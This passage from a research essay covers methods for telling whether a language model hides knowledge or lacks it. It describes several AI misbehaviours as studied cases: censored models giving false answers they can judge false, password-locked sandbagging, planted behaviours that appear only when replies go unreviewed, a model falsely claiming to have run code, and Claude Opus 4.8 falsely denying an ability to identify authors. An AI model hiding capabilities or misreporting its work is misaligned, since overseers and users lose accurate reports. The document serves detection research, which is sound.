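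To test whether the chatbot knows the mayor's name, someone could take a page of local history, change several names, including the mayor's, and ask the chatbot to correct any mistakes. If it restores the mayor's real name, and nothing else on the page gives the name away, such as a mention of the mayor's better-known brother, then it knows the name. If it leaves the false name in place, it may not know the real one, but it may also have missed the error, or its refusal training may cover this kind of request too.

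### Matched questions on permitted topics

If a model declines to answer a sensitive question, the tester can ask about something equally obscure that no rule covers. Suppose that, when asked about 100 small Danish towns in 1987, a chatbot names the newspaper for 60 but the mayor for only three. If both facts appeared about equally often in its training text, obscurity alone would not explain the gap well.

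Matching topics for obscurity is difficult, and a mismatch can have a large effect. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare facts it encoded. A tester who compared a rare sensitive topic with a popular permitted one could therefore find a recall gap of about 20 percentage points without any suppression.

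*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. No model has learned facts about a place that doesn't exist, so a lack of facts about China can't explain why the Chinese setting produced more refusals than the fictional one. The models could also tell political criticism from help with organizing a protest, even though some refused both. But the requests were mostly for help with a task, so these refusals don't show whether the models know any particular fact about Chinese politics.

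Controls can also show that something other than the model caused a refusal. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, compares requests built on benign claims with requests built on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, complied with the critical requests less often by 64 percentage points, but its provider's filter had blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests before the model could reply. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical requests (83%) than with the benign ones (70%), so its refusals looked like general caution about politics.

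### Comparison with an earlier version

A tester can compare the chatbot with its base model, which has had no training in what to decline. The tester might give the base model a sentence to continue, such as "In 1987 the mayor of the town was". If the base model reliably completes it with the right name and the chatbot doesn't, post-training caused the difference.

Further training can erase a fact as well as hide it, and either would produce the same contrast between the base model and the chatbot. To show suppression, the tester therefore also needs some sign that the current chatbot retains the fact. Companies seldom release the base models behind their commercial chatbots, and an older chatbot is a poor substitute because its developer may have pretrained it on different text.

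A comparison of two versions is more informative with a second pair of models as a control. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes such a comparison, using internal activations instead of answers. After training on harmless text, the base version of Qwen2.5 had activations close to the chat version's on most topics, but they remained very different on topics politically sensitive in China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. This suggests that Qwen's post-training treated these topics differently, although it doesn't show which facts either version has learned.

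### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Each of these tests gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. Suppose a test gets the right answer from half of the models that have a fact and from 1% of those that don't. If a model is equally likely to have or lack the fact before the test, a success multiplies the odds that it has the fact by 0.50 / 0.01 = 50, which raises the probability to 98%. A failure multiplies the odds that it lacks the fact by 0.99 / 0.50 ≈ 2, which raises that probability only to 66%.

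A failure to answer has many more possible explanations than a correct answer that is hard to guess. The model might not know the fact, the question might be badly worded, the suppression might be too strong for the test, or the model might be unable to retrieve a fact it has. Models often fail to retrieve facts even when nobody wants them hidden. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded nearly all the facts in the test set but could not recall 11–12% of the set, even with reasoning switched on.

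Repeating the test in other forms helps only if the model would fail them for different reasons. A model that has learned to avoid the mayor's name everywhere would fail them all for that one reason.

A tester can make a failure more informative by first trying the test on models known to be hiding something, such as those Cywiński and colleagues built. If the test recovers 95% of the hidden facts, a failure multiplies the odds of ignorance by 0.99 / 0.05 ≈ 20, for a probability of 95%. But a developer's suppression may work differently from the suppression in these test models.

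### Models trained to censor political topics

Chinese developers train their models to withhold political facts that are easy to check elsewhere, which gives researchers a ready-made test case. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues used these models to compare ways of getting a model to reveal the truth. They worked mainly with two open models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

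The test had 90 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, the spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. To list the facts for each question, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, answer it 20 times. They split the answers into single claims, merged duplicates, dropped claims that appeared fewer than three times, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the rest. This produced more than 1,500 facts. For example, one fact about the 2008 arrest of the dissident Liu Xiaobo is that he helped draft a manifesto called Charter 08. Because a language model did the checking, an error it shared with GPT-4.1 mini could have survived.

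The censored models' own answers are the evidence that they know these facts. In ordinary chat, Qwen3-32B's average answer mentioned 45% of the listed facts. Over ten answers to the same question, the model stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them.

The researchers then tried several ways to get more truthful answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness and checked whether it contradicted any listed fact.

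| Method | Qwen3-32B: score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a false claim | Qwen3-VL-8B: score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 43 | 37% | 17 | 45% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52 | 35% | 20 | 36% |
| Truthful answers on other subjects placed before the question | 66 | 21% | 26 | 48% |
| Question posed outside the usual chat format | 63 | 17% | 35 | 29% |
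| Fine-tuning on general honesty | 52 | 33% | 40 | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94 | 4% | 94 | 4% |

Changing the setting of the question helped Qwen3-32B more than telling it to be truthful. Much larger models also improved when the researchers posed the questions outside the chat format. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 15 to 83, and Qwen3.5-397B's rose from 27 to 76. Fine-tuning worked best for the smaller Qwen model, raising the share of facts it stated more often than it contradicted across ten answers from 26% to 73%.

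Casademunt and colleagues suspect that some of these methods work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Filling the conversation with ordinary chat replies unrelated to truthfulness also raised Qwen3-32B's score noticeably. If censorship training mostly used single questions in a standard chat format, its effect may weaken when the conversation looks different.

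No method removed all the false answers, probably for several reasons. GPT-4.1 mini made a false claim in 4% of its answers, so some errors would remain even without censorship. The small Qwen model probably also lacks some of the facts. And censorship training can teach a model false statements as well as refusals. In a version of the small model with its refusal direction removed, refusals fell from 18% of answers to less than 1%, but the share of answers with a false claim rose from 45% to 58%. This version often gave the official account of events where the original had refused.

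### A model as judge of its own answers

The most useful result for understanding self-reports comes from another part of the study, in which the researchers showed each Qwen model its own earlier answers and asked it to judge them in two ways. One prompt presented the answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. The other was a follow-up question in the same conversation, which asked the model whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

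They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of untruthful answers that the judge flagged and the share of truthful answers that it passed. Guessing scores 50%. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers as another model's, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and passed 91.7% of the truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3%.

| Who judged the answers, and how | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
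|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same Qwen model, told that another model wrote them | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same Qwen model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |

Qwen3-32B came within six percentage points of the uncensored judge. The real gap may be smaller, since GPT-4.1 mini supplied the facts that defined a truthful answer. The small model was 13 points behind, mostly because it flagged 29% of its truthful answers as untruthful. It also flagged 95.5% of its untruthful answers.

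So a model can give a false answer and then, with the same weights, judge that answer false. Its censorship training changed what it says when a user asks about the topic, but had much less effect on how it assesses someone else's statement. Its first answer is therefore not a reliable report of what it knows.

Asking for a confession did worse with both models, and with the small one it did worse than guessing. That model admitted a fault after 52% of its truthful answers and only 21% of its untruthful ones. A score this far below chance suggests that the model was responding to a real difference between the two kinds of answer. The small model may have scored so low because the question also asked about bias. A model trained on the official account might treat a truthful answer about Xinjiang as biased and apologize for it.

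Asking a chatbot "Were you honest just now?" is therefore a poor way to check whether it is hiding something. It would be better to open a new conversation, quote the answer as someone else's, and ask whether it is correct. The model then judges the answer using its knowledge of the world, without relying on introspection.

The result has limits. The prompt also covered bias and evasion, so a model could have flagged some answers because they sounded like propaganda, without knowing the facts. The researchers left out answers that their measures rated inconsistently, which made the task easier. And a plain "I don't know" contains no claim about the subject that the model could judge. For the Danish mayor, the tester would have to list several possible names and ask which is right, making it a multiple-choice test again.

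### How the questions were chosen, and whether the models guessed

The selection process favored questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over questions that it refused, so the 90 test questions are not a typical sample of what these models decline. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, and Qwen3-32B answered each five times. GPT-4.1 gave each answer 0 for false information, 50 for a refusal or 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. Only 6% of Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers in the test were refusals. The study is therefore stronger evidence about false answers than about false claims of ignorance.

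Choosing the questions with the lowest scores could also have included some that Qwen3-32B got wrong out of ignorance. To limit this, the researchers had asked GPT-5.2 for well-known aspects of each topic. The selection also favors questions on which the model happened to score badly in its first five attempts, and those scores would rise on a retest whatever the method. But this can't explain the gains in the table, because the researchers also generated new answers for ordinary chat.

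The models could have guessed some of the facts. None of the methods used material about the censored topics, so they can't have taught the models the answers, and some facts would be hard to guess, such as that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired Charter 08. But another listed fact is that videos of a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media, which a model could assume about almost any such event. Posing the question outside the chat format also made guessing easier, because the text implied that the official account was false, and a model could have scored some points by reversing that account.

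If the models had been guessing freely, they should also have made more false claims, but they made fewer with the methods that worked best on Qwen3-32B. This is good evidence against guessing as the main explanation, but the count includes only claims that contradict a listed fact, so it misses other invented details. A stricter test would add plausible but invented accusations to the list and ask the model which entries are true. A model that knew the history should reject the inventions, while one guessing what the government's critics say would accept many of them.

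## Telling suppression from ignorance by retraining the model or reading its internal states

Questioning a model can fail to reveal a fact that its training has thoroughly suppressed. A tester who can change the model's weights can also train it briefly and see whether the fact comes back, and one who can record its activations can look for the fact in its internal states. Either method can seem to find knowledge that the model never had, so the tester also needs to try it on a model that certainly lacks the knowledge.

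### Training on some facts and testing on others

Suppose a chatbot declines to name the 1987 mayors of 500 Danish towns. A tester fine-tunes it on the right answers for 400 of the towns, then asks about the other 100. One town's mayor can't be worked out from another's, so if the chatbot now names most of the remaining mayors, it must already have stored their names, and the training must have weakened a general tendency to withhold them.

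The main false positive is that retraining can teach the model the fact. Testing on facts left out of the training largely prevents this, but the model may still become a better guesser, for example by learning that many of the mayors are called Hansen. To measure that effect, the tester gives the same training to a control model that never learned the names:

recovered knowledge = gain of the tested model − gain of the control model

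If the chatbot rises from 2% to 60% on the remaining towns and the control rises from 1% to 5%, the chatbot's gain is 58 − 4 = 54 percentage points larger.

Some tests instead measure how quickly a model relearns the same facts. These need a control even more, because without one nobody can tell whether 50 training steps is fast or slow.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Researchers can test whether brief training recovers a hidden ability only if they have a model known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a capable model on good solutions to programming problems when the problem came with a password, and on poor solutions in the style of a much weaker model when it didn't. The model then programmed well only when the prompt contained the password. They did the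 same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

The researchers then tried to restore the good performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries far less information than a whole program. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

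The results depended on the quality of the examples. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models surpassed Llama but often stayed well below their own best level. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, marking the model's attempts only as right or wrong. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few right answers to reward.

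A commercial chatbot might be harder to unlock, because Greenblatt and colleagues specially trained the ability before hiding it, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, small models that learned the password rule from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

### How much the training adds

Brief training can restore so much because the model has little left to learn. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, out of the billions in a typical model, closed up to half of the performance gap between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one.

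Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training examples that also helps on new questions:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the trained model's average loss on new questions. The loss is 2 bits if the model guesses evenly among four options and close to 0 if it is nearly certain of the right one.

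Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per question and finish at 0.2. The first has a hidden skill and makes the whole improvement after four examples, so its EDL is 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 bits. The second has to learn the skill and improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Its loss is on average 0.9 bits above its final level, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The second model therefore took in over 100 times as much information as the first. *Bits That Count* applied the measure to real models and found that teaching an ability took orders of magnitude more information than eliciting one.

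Retraining separates suppression from ignorance more clearly when the test uses unrelated facts, such as the names of different towns' mayors, rather than skills. Training a model on some of the names, no matter how long, can't teach it the others, though it may get better at guessing. Only a model that already knew the other names should improve much on towns left out of the training.

Scores can also jump early in training because the model has learned the format of the answers. If the tester accepts only replies that begin "The answer is", a model can gain many points just by learning that phrase. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer. A control model would also reveal the problem, because it would make the same jump.

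*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a test on real facts. The Gene Ontology, a catalog of biological functions, gives each term an ID number that nobody could infer from the term. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers sampled a model's answers with high randomness and counted a fact as latent if the right number ever appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the terms. Afterward, it got 5.8% of the other terms right, all of which it had previously got wrong. These gains were concentrated among the latent facts and were negligible among the 338 terms with no sign of latent knowledge.

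This supports the logic of the retraining test, because learning some numbers didn't teach the model the others. But the low overall figure also shows why a failed test is weak evidence of ignorance. Nobody had trained the model to hide these numbers, so retraining had no shared habit to undo. When each fact is hard to recall for its own reasons, retraining the model on some of them may not help it recall the rest.

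### Too little training and too much

When the tester is looking for a behavior instead of a fact, any model can learn it with enough training. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore let the training change only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights, and calculate

R = score after training the fraction *p* / score after training all of them

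where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behavior.

Researchers built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, but only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its replies. The other, the control, never learned to do this. Ten standard methods for exposing hidden behavior could not distinguish the two models in each pair. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 blatant examples of the misbehavior. When 5% of the weights were free to change, the model with the hidden behavior took it up more strongly than its control in all five pairs. Neither model learned anything when too few weights could change, and the control caught up when all of them could.

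The method also detected a behavior that the researchers hadn't planted. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely reports that it has run code, but it took an extensive search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behavior and 0.00 for two that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Safety training may explain part of the difference, since it could make a model slow to learn to recommend drugs whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do so.

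These experiments concern tendencies, not knowledge, because any of the models could already write an angry reply. They suggest testing knowledge with several amounts of training and running the control model at each one.

### Whether unlearning hides facts or deletes them

Retraining is especially useful for checking unlearning methods, which are supposed to delete knowledge but may only hide it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of deletion. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has deleted this fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

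I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and *U* is the unlearning procedure. *I* is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity gives no information about the other.

Nobody can check this condition directly, so Deeb and Roger used the same design as in the example of the 500 towns. They applied unlearning to a whole set of facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. They calculated

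recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies measured after retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with each of the three main unlearning methods, as long as the method left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the knowledge had been hidden, not deleted.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much accuracy was recovered, because a model that guesses among four options still gets 25% right. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of about 53%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the recovery rate is (53 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 80%.

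Retraining can also teach a model test-taking tricks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on a widely used set of questions about dangerous biology. A model retrained on some of these questions could learn that trick and use it on the others. Deeb and Roger used a filtered version of a benchmark that includes this set, so their results on it may be somewhat inflated. Their results on the years of historical events should be less affected.

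Deeb and Roger had a control model that had never learned one of their sets of facts, the random birth years of invented people. After retraining, it scored at most 31.2%. They also used invented birthdays to check that the test can detect facts hidden on purpose. They trained the first half of a model's layers until it knew the birthdays, then trained only the second half to withhold them. Its accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back up to 83%.

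Unlearning sometimes worked much better on knowledge that came from fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on the birthdays. TOFU's invented biographies also enter a model through fine-tuning, so a method that succeeds on TOFU may still fail to delete facts learned in pretraining, such as the mayor's name.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why retraining a model on some hidden facts also brings back others. They found that unlearning mostly changes a few directions in which the model's activations vary most. Many facts share these directions, so reversing the change for some facts reverses it for the others. They designed an addition to existing unlearning methods that works on the remaining directions, and repeated Deeb and Roger's test on questions about cyberattacks. The original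 model scored 57.6%.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining on other questions | Share of the original's above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, a standard method | 28.7% | 54.6% | 91% |
| A newer combination of methods | 20.2% | 37.2% | 37% |
| The same combination with Xiao and colleagues' addition | 25.9% | 31.6% | 20% |

The last column takes 25% as the score for guessing. The bottom row looks close to deletion, but the researchers designed this method to withstand retraining, which makes the test harder to interpret. In their analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses along a given direction is roughly

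1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps, and *c* is a constant. If σ² is small enough, no practical amount of retraining will reverse the change. A score of 31.6% could therefore mean that the facts are gone, or that the method has hidden them where retraining rarely reaches. Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar gap in the test, since a model that hid each fact in a different place might not reveal the others after retraining on some.

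### Models that never saw the material

Control models for facts learned in pretraining are hard to find because most models have read much the same text. O'Brien and colleagues made their own by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on text without material they had filtered out as related to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that the models could not compare the options.

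The researchers compared these models with an unfiltered model trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen topic. Both kinds did badly on direct questions but differed on two other tests.

| Model | Direct questions | Direct questions after training on unrelated Wikipedia text | Questions with the answer in a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | Poor | Improves quickly | Poor |
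| Filtered | Poor | Stays poor | Good |

The Wikipedia text was unrelated to the topic, so it is very unlikely to have taught the unfiltered model the answers. That model must have kept the answers through the circuit breaking.

To apply the passage test to the Danish mayor, the tester pastes in an article that names the mayor and asks the question again. A chatbot that only lacked the name should now give it. If the chatbot still replies that it has no such information, ignorance can't be the whole explanation, although the name may also be missing from its weights.

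The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on text about the topic, so the missing knowledge was slow to teach. However, they were not completely ignorant, and they did better than the models with circuit breaking on ordinary multiple-choice questions. When O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations that would produce correct answers, scores rose on multiple-choice questions but not when the model had to judge each answer separately. They suspect that the changes triggered general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

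Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and predicted medical text about as poorly as models trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

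Rathi and Radford could still train these models to refuse medical questions, and the refusals generalized better than those of an unfiltered model. A trained refusal such as "I shouldn't answer that" therefore doesn't prove that the model has an answer to withhold, since it may know almost nothing about the subject.

### Reading a fact from the activations

A tester who doesn't want to retrain a model can train a probe on its activations instead. *Inside-Out* used probes to compare what models encode with what they express. For each question, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated

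K = pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score / all pairs

They did this once using the probability the model assigned to each answer, and once using a probe that estimated from the model's activations how likely the answer was to be right. The probe's K was higher by an average of 40%. So the models' activations contained information about which answers were right that their output probabilities didn't fully reflect.

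A probe can also learn the facts from its training labels. Suppose a tester trains a probe to read each mayor's political party from the model's activations after the town's name. The labels contain the correct parties, so the probe could memorize the party for each town and score well even if the model never learned them.

One control is to test the probe only on towns that were not in its training data. Another is the control task, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include in their survey of methods for studying models' internal mechanisms. The tester gives each town a random party and trains a second probe on these labels. Then

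selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

If a probe scores 90% with the real parties and 85% with the random ones, its accuracy is mostly evidence that it can memorize. Memorization can't explain the 90% if the probe scores only 52% with the random ones.

Even a selective probe may use clues in the question, as Singh and colleagues' word-only classifier did. The tester should therefore also try a classifier that sees only the question, and run the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the facts. If either does as well as the original probe, that probe's result is not evidence of what the first model knows.

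A probe's failure to find a fact is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. A fact can be in the weights without appearing in the activations for a particular prompt.

### Trying the methods on a known secret

To test these methods, researchers need models whose secrets are already known to them. Besides the model that denied knowing the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues built two other kinds. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The other follows an instruction written in Base64, a way of encoding text, and won't reveal the instruction. A smaller language model, the auditor, tried to guess each secret with or without the method being tested.

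One of these methods, the logit lens, takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into words. In one example, the model replied that it had no information about the user's gender, while its middle layers strongly indicated that the user was a woman. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, and another method sometimes produced words for both genders.

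On ordinary requests, words extracted from the model's internal states helped the auditor guess the secret. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted words the same way from the original model, which had never learned the secret. These words generally did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful words reflected the learned secret rather than the prompts. The Base64 model was an exception, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

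The internal methods worked less well when the auditor's prompts asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The same could be true of a chatbot that replies "I don't have that information" when asked about the mayor. A tester would do better to record the chatbot's activations while it does a task that requires the mayor's name, such as correcting a page of local history.

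The most successful methods didn't need access to the model's internal states. In one of them, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and had the model continue. The auditor then found the secret more than 90% of the time for the gender and Base64 models, but the method was much less effective for the secret word. It can also produce false positives, because nearly any model will complete "The mayor in 1987 was" with some name. Giving the same opening to a model that never learned the name would show how often it guesses correctly.

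These scores also depend on how the researchers trained the models. In an earlier version, the training for the secret word and the user's gender included no unrelated conversations. This biased the activations toward the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

### Turning activations into sentences

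The logit lens produces only a list of words, which the tester has to interpret. Newer tools, including two covered in Barez and colleagues' survey, produce whole sentences. Patchscopes copies an activation into a second run of the same model, with a prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation represents. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. A tester could give it the activations from just before the chatbot declined and ask for the mayor's name.

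The translator is a language model, so it can make up an answer. If it replies "Jensen", the name may have come from the chatbot's activations, from the translator's own knowledge, or from a guess at a plausible Danish surname. The tester can check by giving the translator activations from a model that never learned the name, or from the chatbot as it processes a question about a different town. If the translator still replies "Jensen", the name probably didn't come from the chatbot's activations.

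The result is easier to interpret when the translator is an unmodified copy of the chatbot. The two have the same weights, so if the copy gives a name far more often than chance would predict, that is evidence that the chatbot knows the name too, whether the copy read it from the chatbot's internal states or supplied it from its own knowledge. This reasoning fails if someone has fine-tuned the translator on text that contains the name.

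An invented name would look just like a real one, so a tester could check a name from a translator by listing it with other plausible names and seeing whether the chatbot reliably picks it out.

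## A disputed case: naming the author of an anonymous text

In 2026, two versions of Claude responded differently when users asked them to name the author of an unsigned text from the text alone. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, did this for a number of people who write online. Opus 4.8, released in late May, often replied that it couldn't. It is unsettled whether the newer model lost the ability or learned to deny it. Users could investigate only by questioning the models, because outsiders can't retrain Claude or record its activations without its weights, which Anthropic doesn't release.

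### The reports on Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by pasting in her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column about the television series *Servant of the People*. ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Opus 4.7 also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had to prompt more forcefully for the application essay, because Claude tended to refuse to identify a student. The model failed on passages by friends who had published little under their own names.

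Piper found the model's justifications "often absolute nonsense". For the film review, Claude's explanation was that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, famously love the film. Piper doubts that they do, and thinks such explanations are "manufactured after the fact", which would make them confabulations. But the model could instead have held a false belief about the film's admirers and used it to identify her, which would be an honest error. Opus 4.7 also named her from texts that didn't mention the film, so it can't always have depended on that clue.

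Other writers repeated the test. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude named from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Claude needed fewer words to name her from the eulogy she gave for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details.

In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), a self-described minor internet personality, reports testing whether Claude could name the author of an anonymous text. Stevens wrote two paragraphs about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move for the test and put them after a prompt saying that Claude had already shown impressive skill at identifying authors. Claude reliably gave the right name, but not when given the prompt alone. It needed encouragement before it could identify some other people, partly because, Stevens writes, it "really strongly believes that it's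 incapable of completing the task".

Stevens also notes that Claude claims to know nothing about the user when asked in a separate chat. This may well be true, since the model has no sample of the user's writing at that point. But if the model says it can't identify the author of a text and then does so, its claim was false.

The most useful counts come from *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, by the Finnish AI researcher Olli Järviniemi. ("Truesight" is slang for the ability to name the author of an anonymous text.) Järviniemi gave the model recent private texts and no other information. The model's built-in reasoning was switched off, but the prompt asked it to think aloud before answering.

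| Text | Opus 4.7 named the author | Opus 4.6 named the author |
|---|---|---|
| Two short messages about these experiments, translated from Finnish | 12 of 30 | 3 of 6 |
| The first of those messages alone, in Finnish | At most 4 of 30 | Not reported |
| About 500 words in English on programming a card game | Consistently; 6 of 6 with the passage naming the game removed | 0 of 6 |
| About 500 words in English on philosophy of science | Consistently; 6 of 12 after cuts, then 0 of 12 after one more sentence | 0 of 6 |
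| About 300 words in Finnish proving Pythagoras' theorem | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

On the first input, the model named Kaj Sotala, another Finnish writer, in 17 of its 18 wrong answers and "Oliver Järviniemi" in the other. In 14 of the 30 attempts, its reasoning also brought up a different Oliver and rejected him because he wasn't Finnish. Järviniemi suspects that the model recognized the author more often than it could recall the right first name.

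### Topic clues, leaks and famous names

A model can name an author without recognizing the author's style. If it infers that a text comes from a Finn in the rationalist community, an online circle interested in reasoning and AI, only a few well-known names remain. Sotala asked Opus 4.7 for its top five guesses on each of five posts. The model put Sotala first every time, but its other guesses all came from the same community or its fringes, and some of those people write very differently. This suggests that the model may rely on community and subject matter. Sotala also considers that the model may have recognized the author by style first and then listed similar people.

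Järviniemi's cuts provide some evidence that style helped the model identify the author. Removing one sentence lowered the score from 6 of 12 to 0 of 12, and that sentence was an awkwardly phrased remark about other people's opinions that said little about the topic. If the true rate had stayed at one in two, the chance of 12 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,000. Because a single sentence can matter this much, it is hard to compare reports from people who used different passages.

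Information about the user can also leak into the test. In a comment on Piper's article, a reader reports first getting wrong names, most of which were on a list of favorite writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 repeatedly named Piper. Piper had largely ruled out such a leak in her own case by repeating the test on a friend's computer and through the API, the channel that programs use to reach the model.

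Models are also more likely to identify famous authors correctly because they guess famous names when a text contains few clues. Järviniemi gave Opus 4.7 one bland sentence about a conversation with the writer's mother. When the model did guess, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. If Alexander had submitted that sentence, the model would have seemed remarkably good at identifying authors.

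The published reports also overrepresent successes. In a post reproduced in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026), Piper says she reveals her secret tests only "when they fall". This is a sensible way to keep a test out of training data, but readers hear much less about the models that failed than about the one that passed.

### What changed with Opus 4.8

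After Opus 4.8 came out, users reported in online discussions that it refused the task much more often. In one user's paraphrase of a typical refusal, the model replied that it was incapable of the task and wouldn't pretend otherwise, and that reports of earlier Claude models succeeding were either wishful reading or an attempt to manipulate it.

The wrong guesses are harder to explain. Opus 4.7 had often identified one user, but Opus 4.8 never did, even when it agreed to guess and the prompts were as close as possible to the old ones. Another user spent four turns persuading Opus 4.8 to try, and its first twenty guesses were all wrong. Opus 4.7 got the same text right at once and called it a fun puzzle. A third user saw a decline on a small set of samples with Piper's prompt.

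The user who needed four turns of persuasion had earlier seen Opus 4.8 correctly name the author of an unpublished post from 500 words of it, with the most obvious clues removed. The user has written a great deal online, and Claude models had been able to name them since Opus 4.5. So unless that success was a lucky guess, Opus 4.8's claim that it couldn't do the task was false as a general statement. It may still have been true for many less prominent authors.

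### Tests on later models

On November 24, 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They collected 18,677 texts whose authorship was never public or which appeared online too recently for most of the models to have trained on them. The models had to name each text's author from that text alone, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and Claude Opus 5.5 named 49%. On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time and Opus 5.5 did so 17% of the time.

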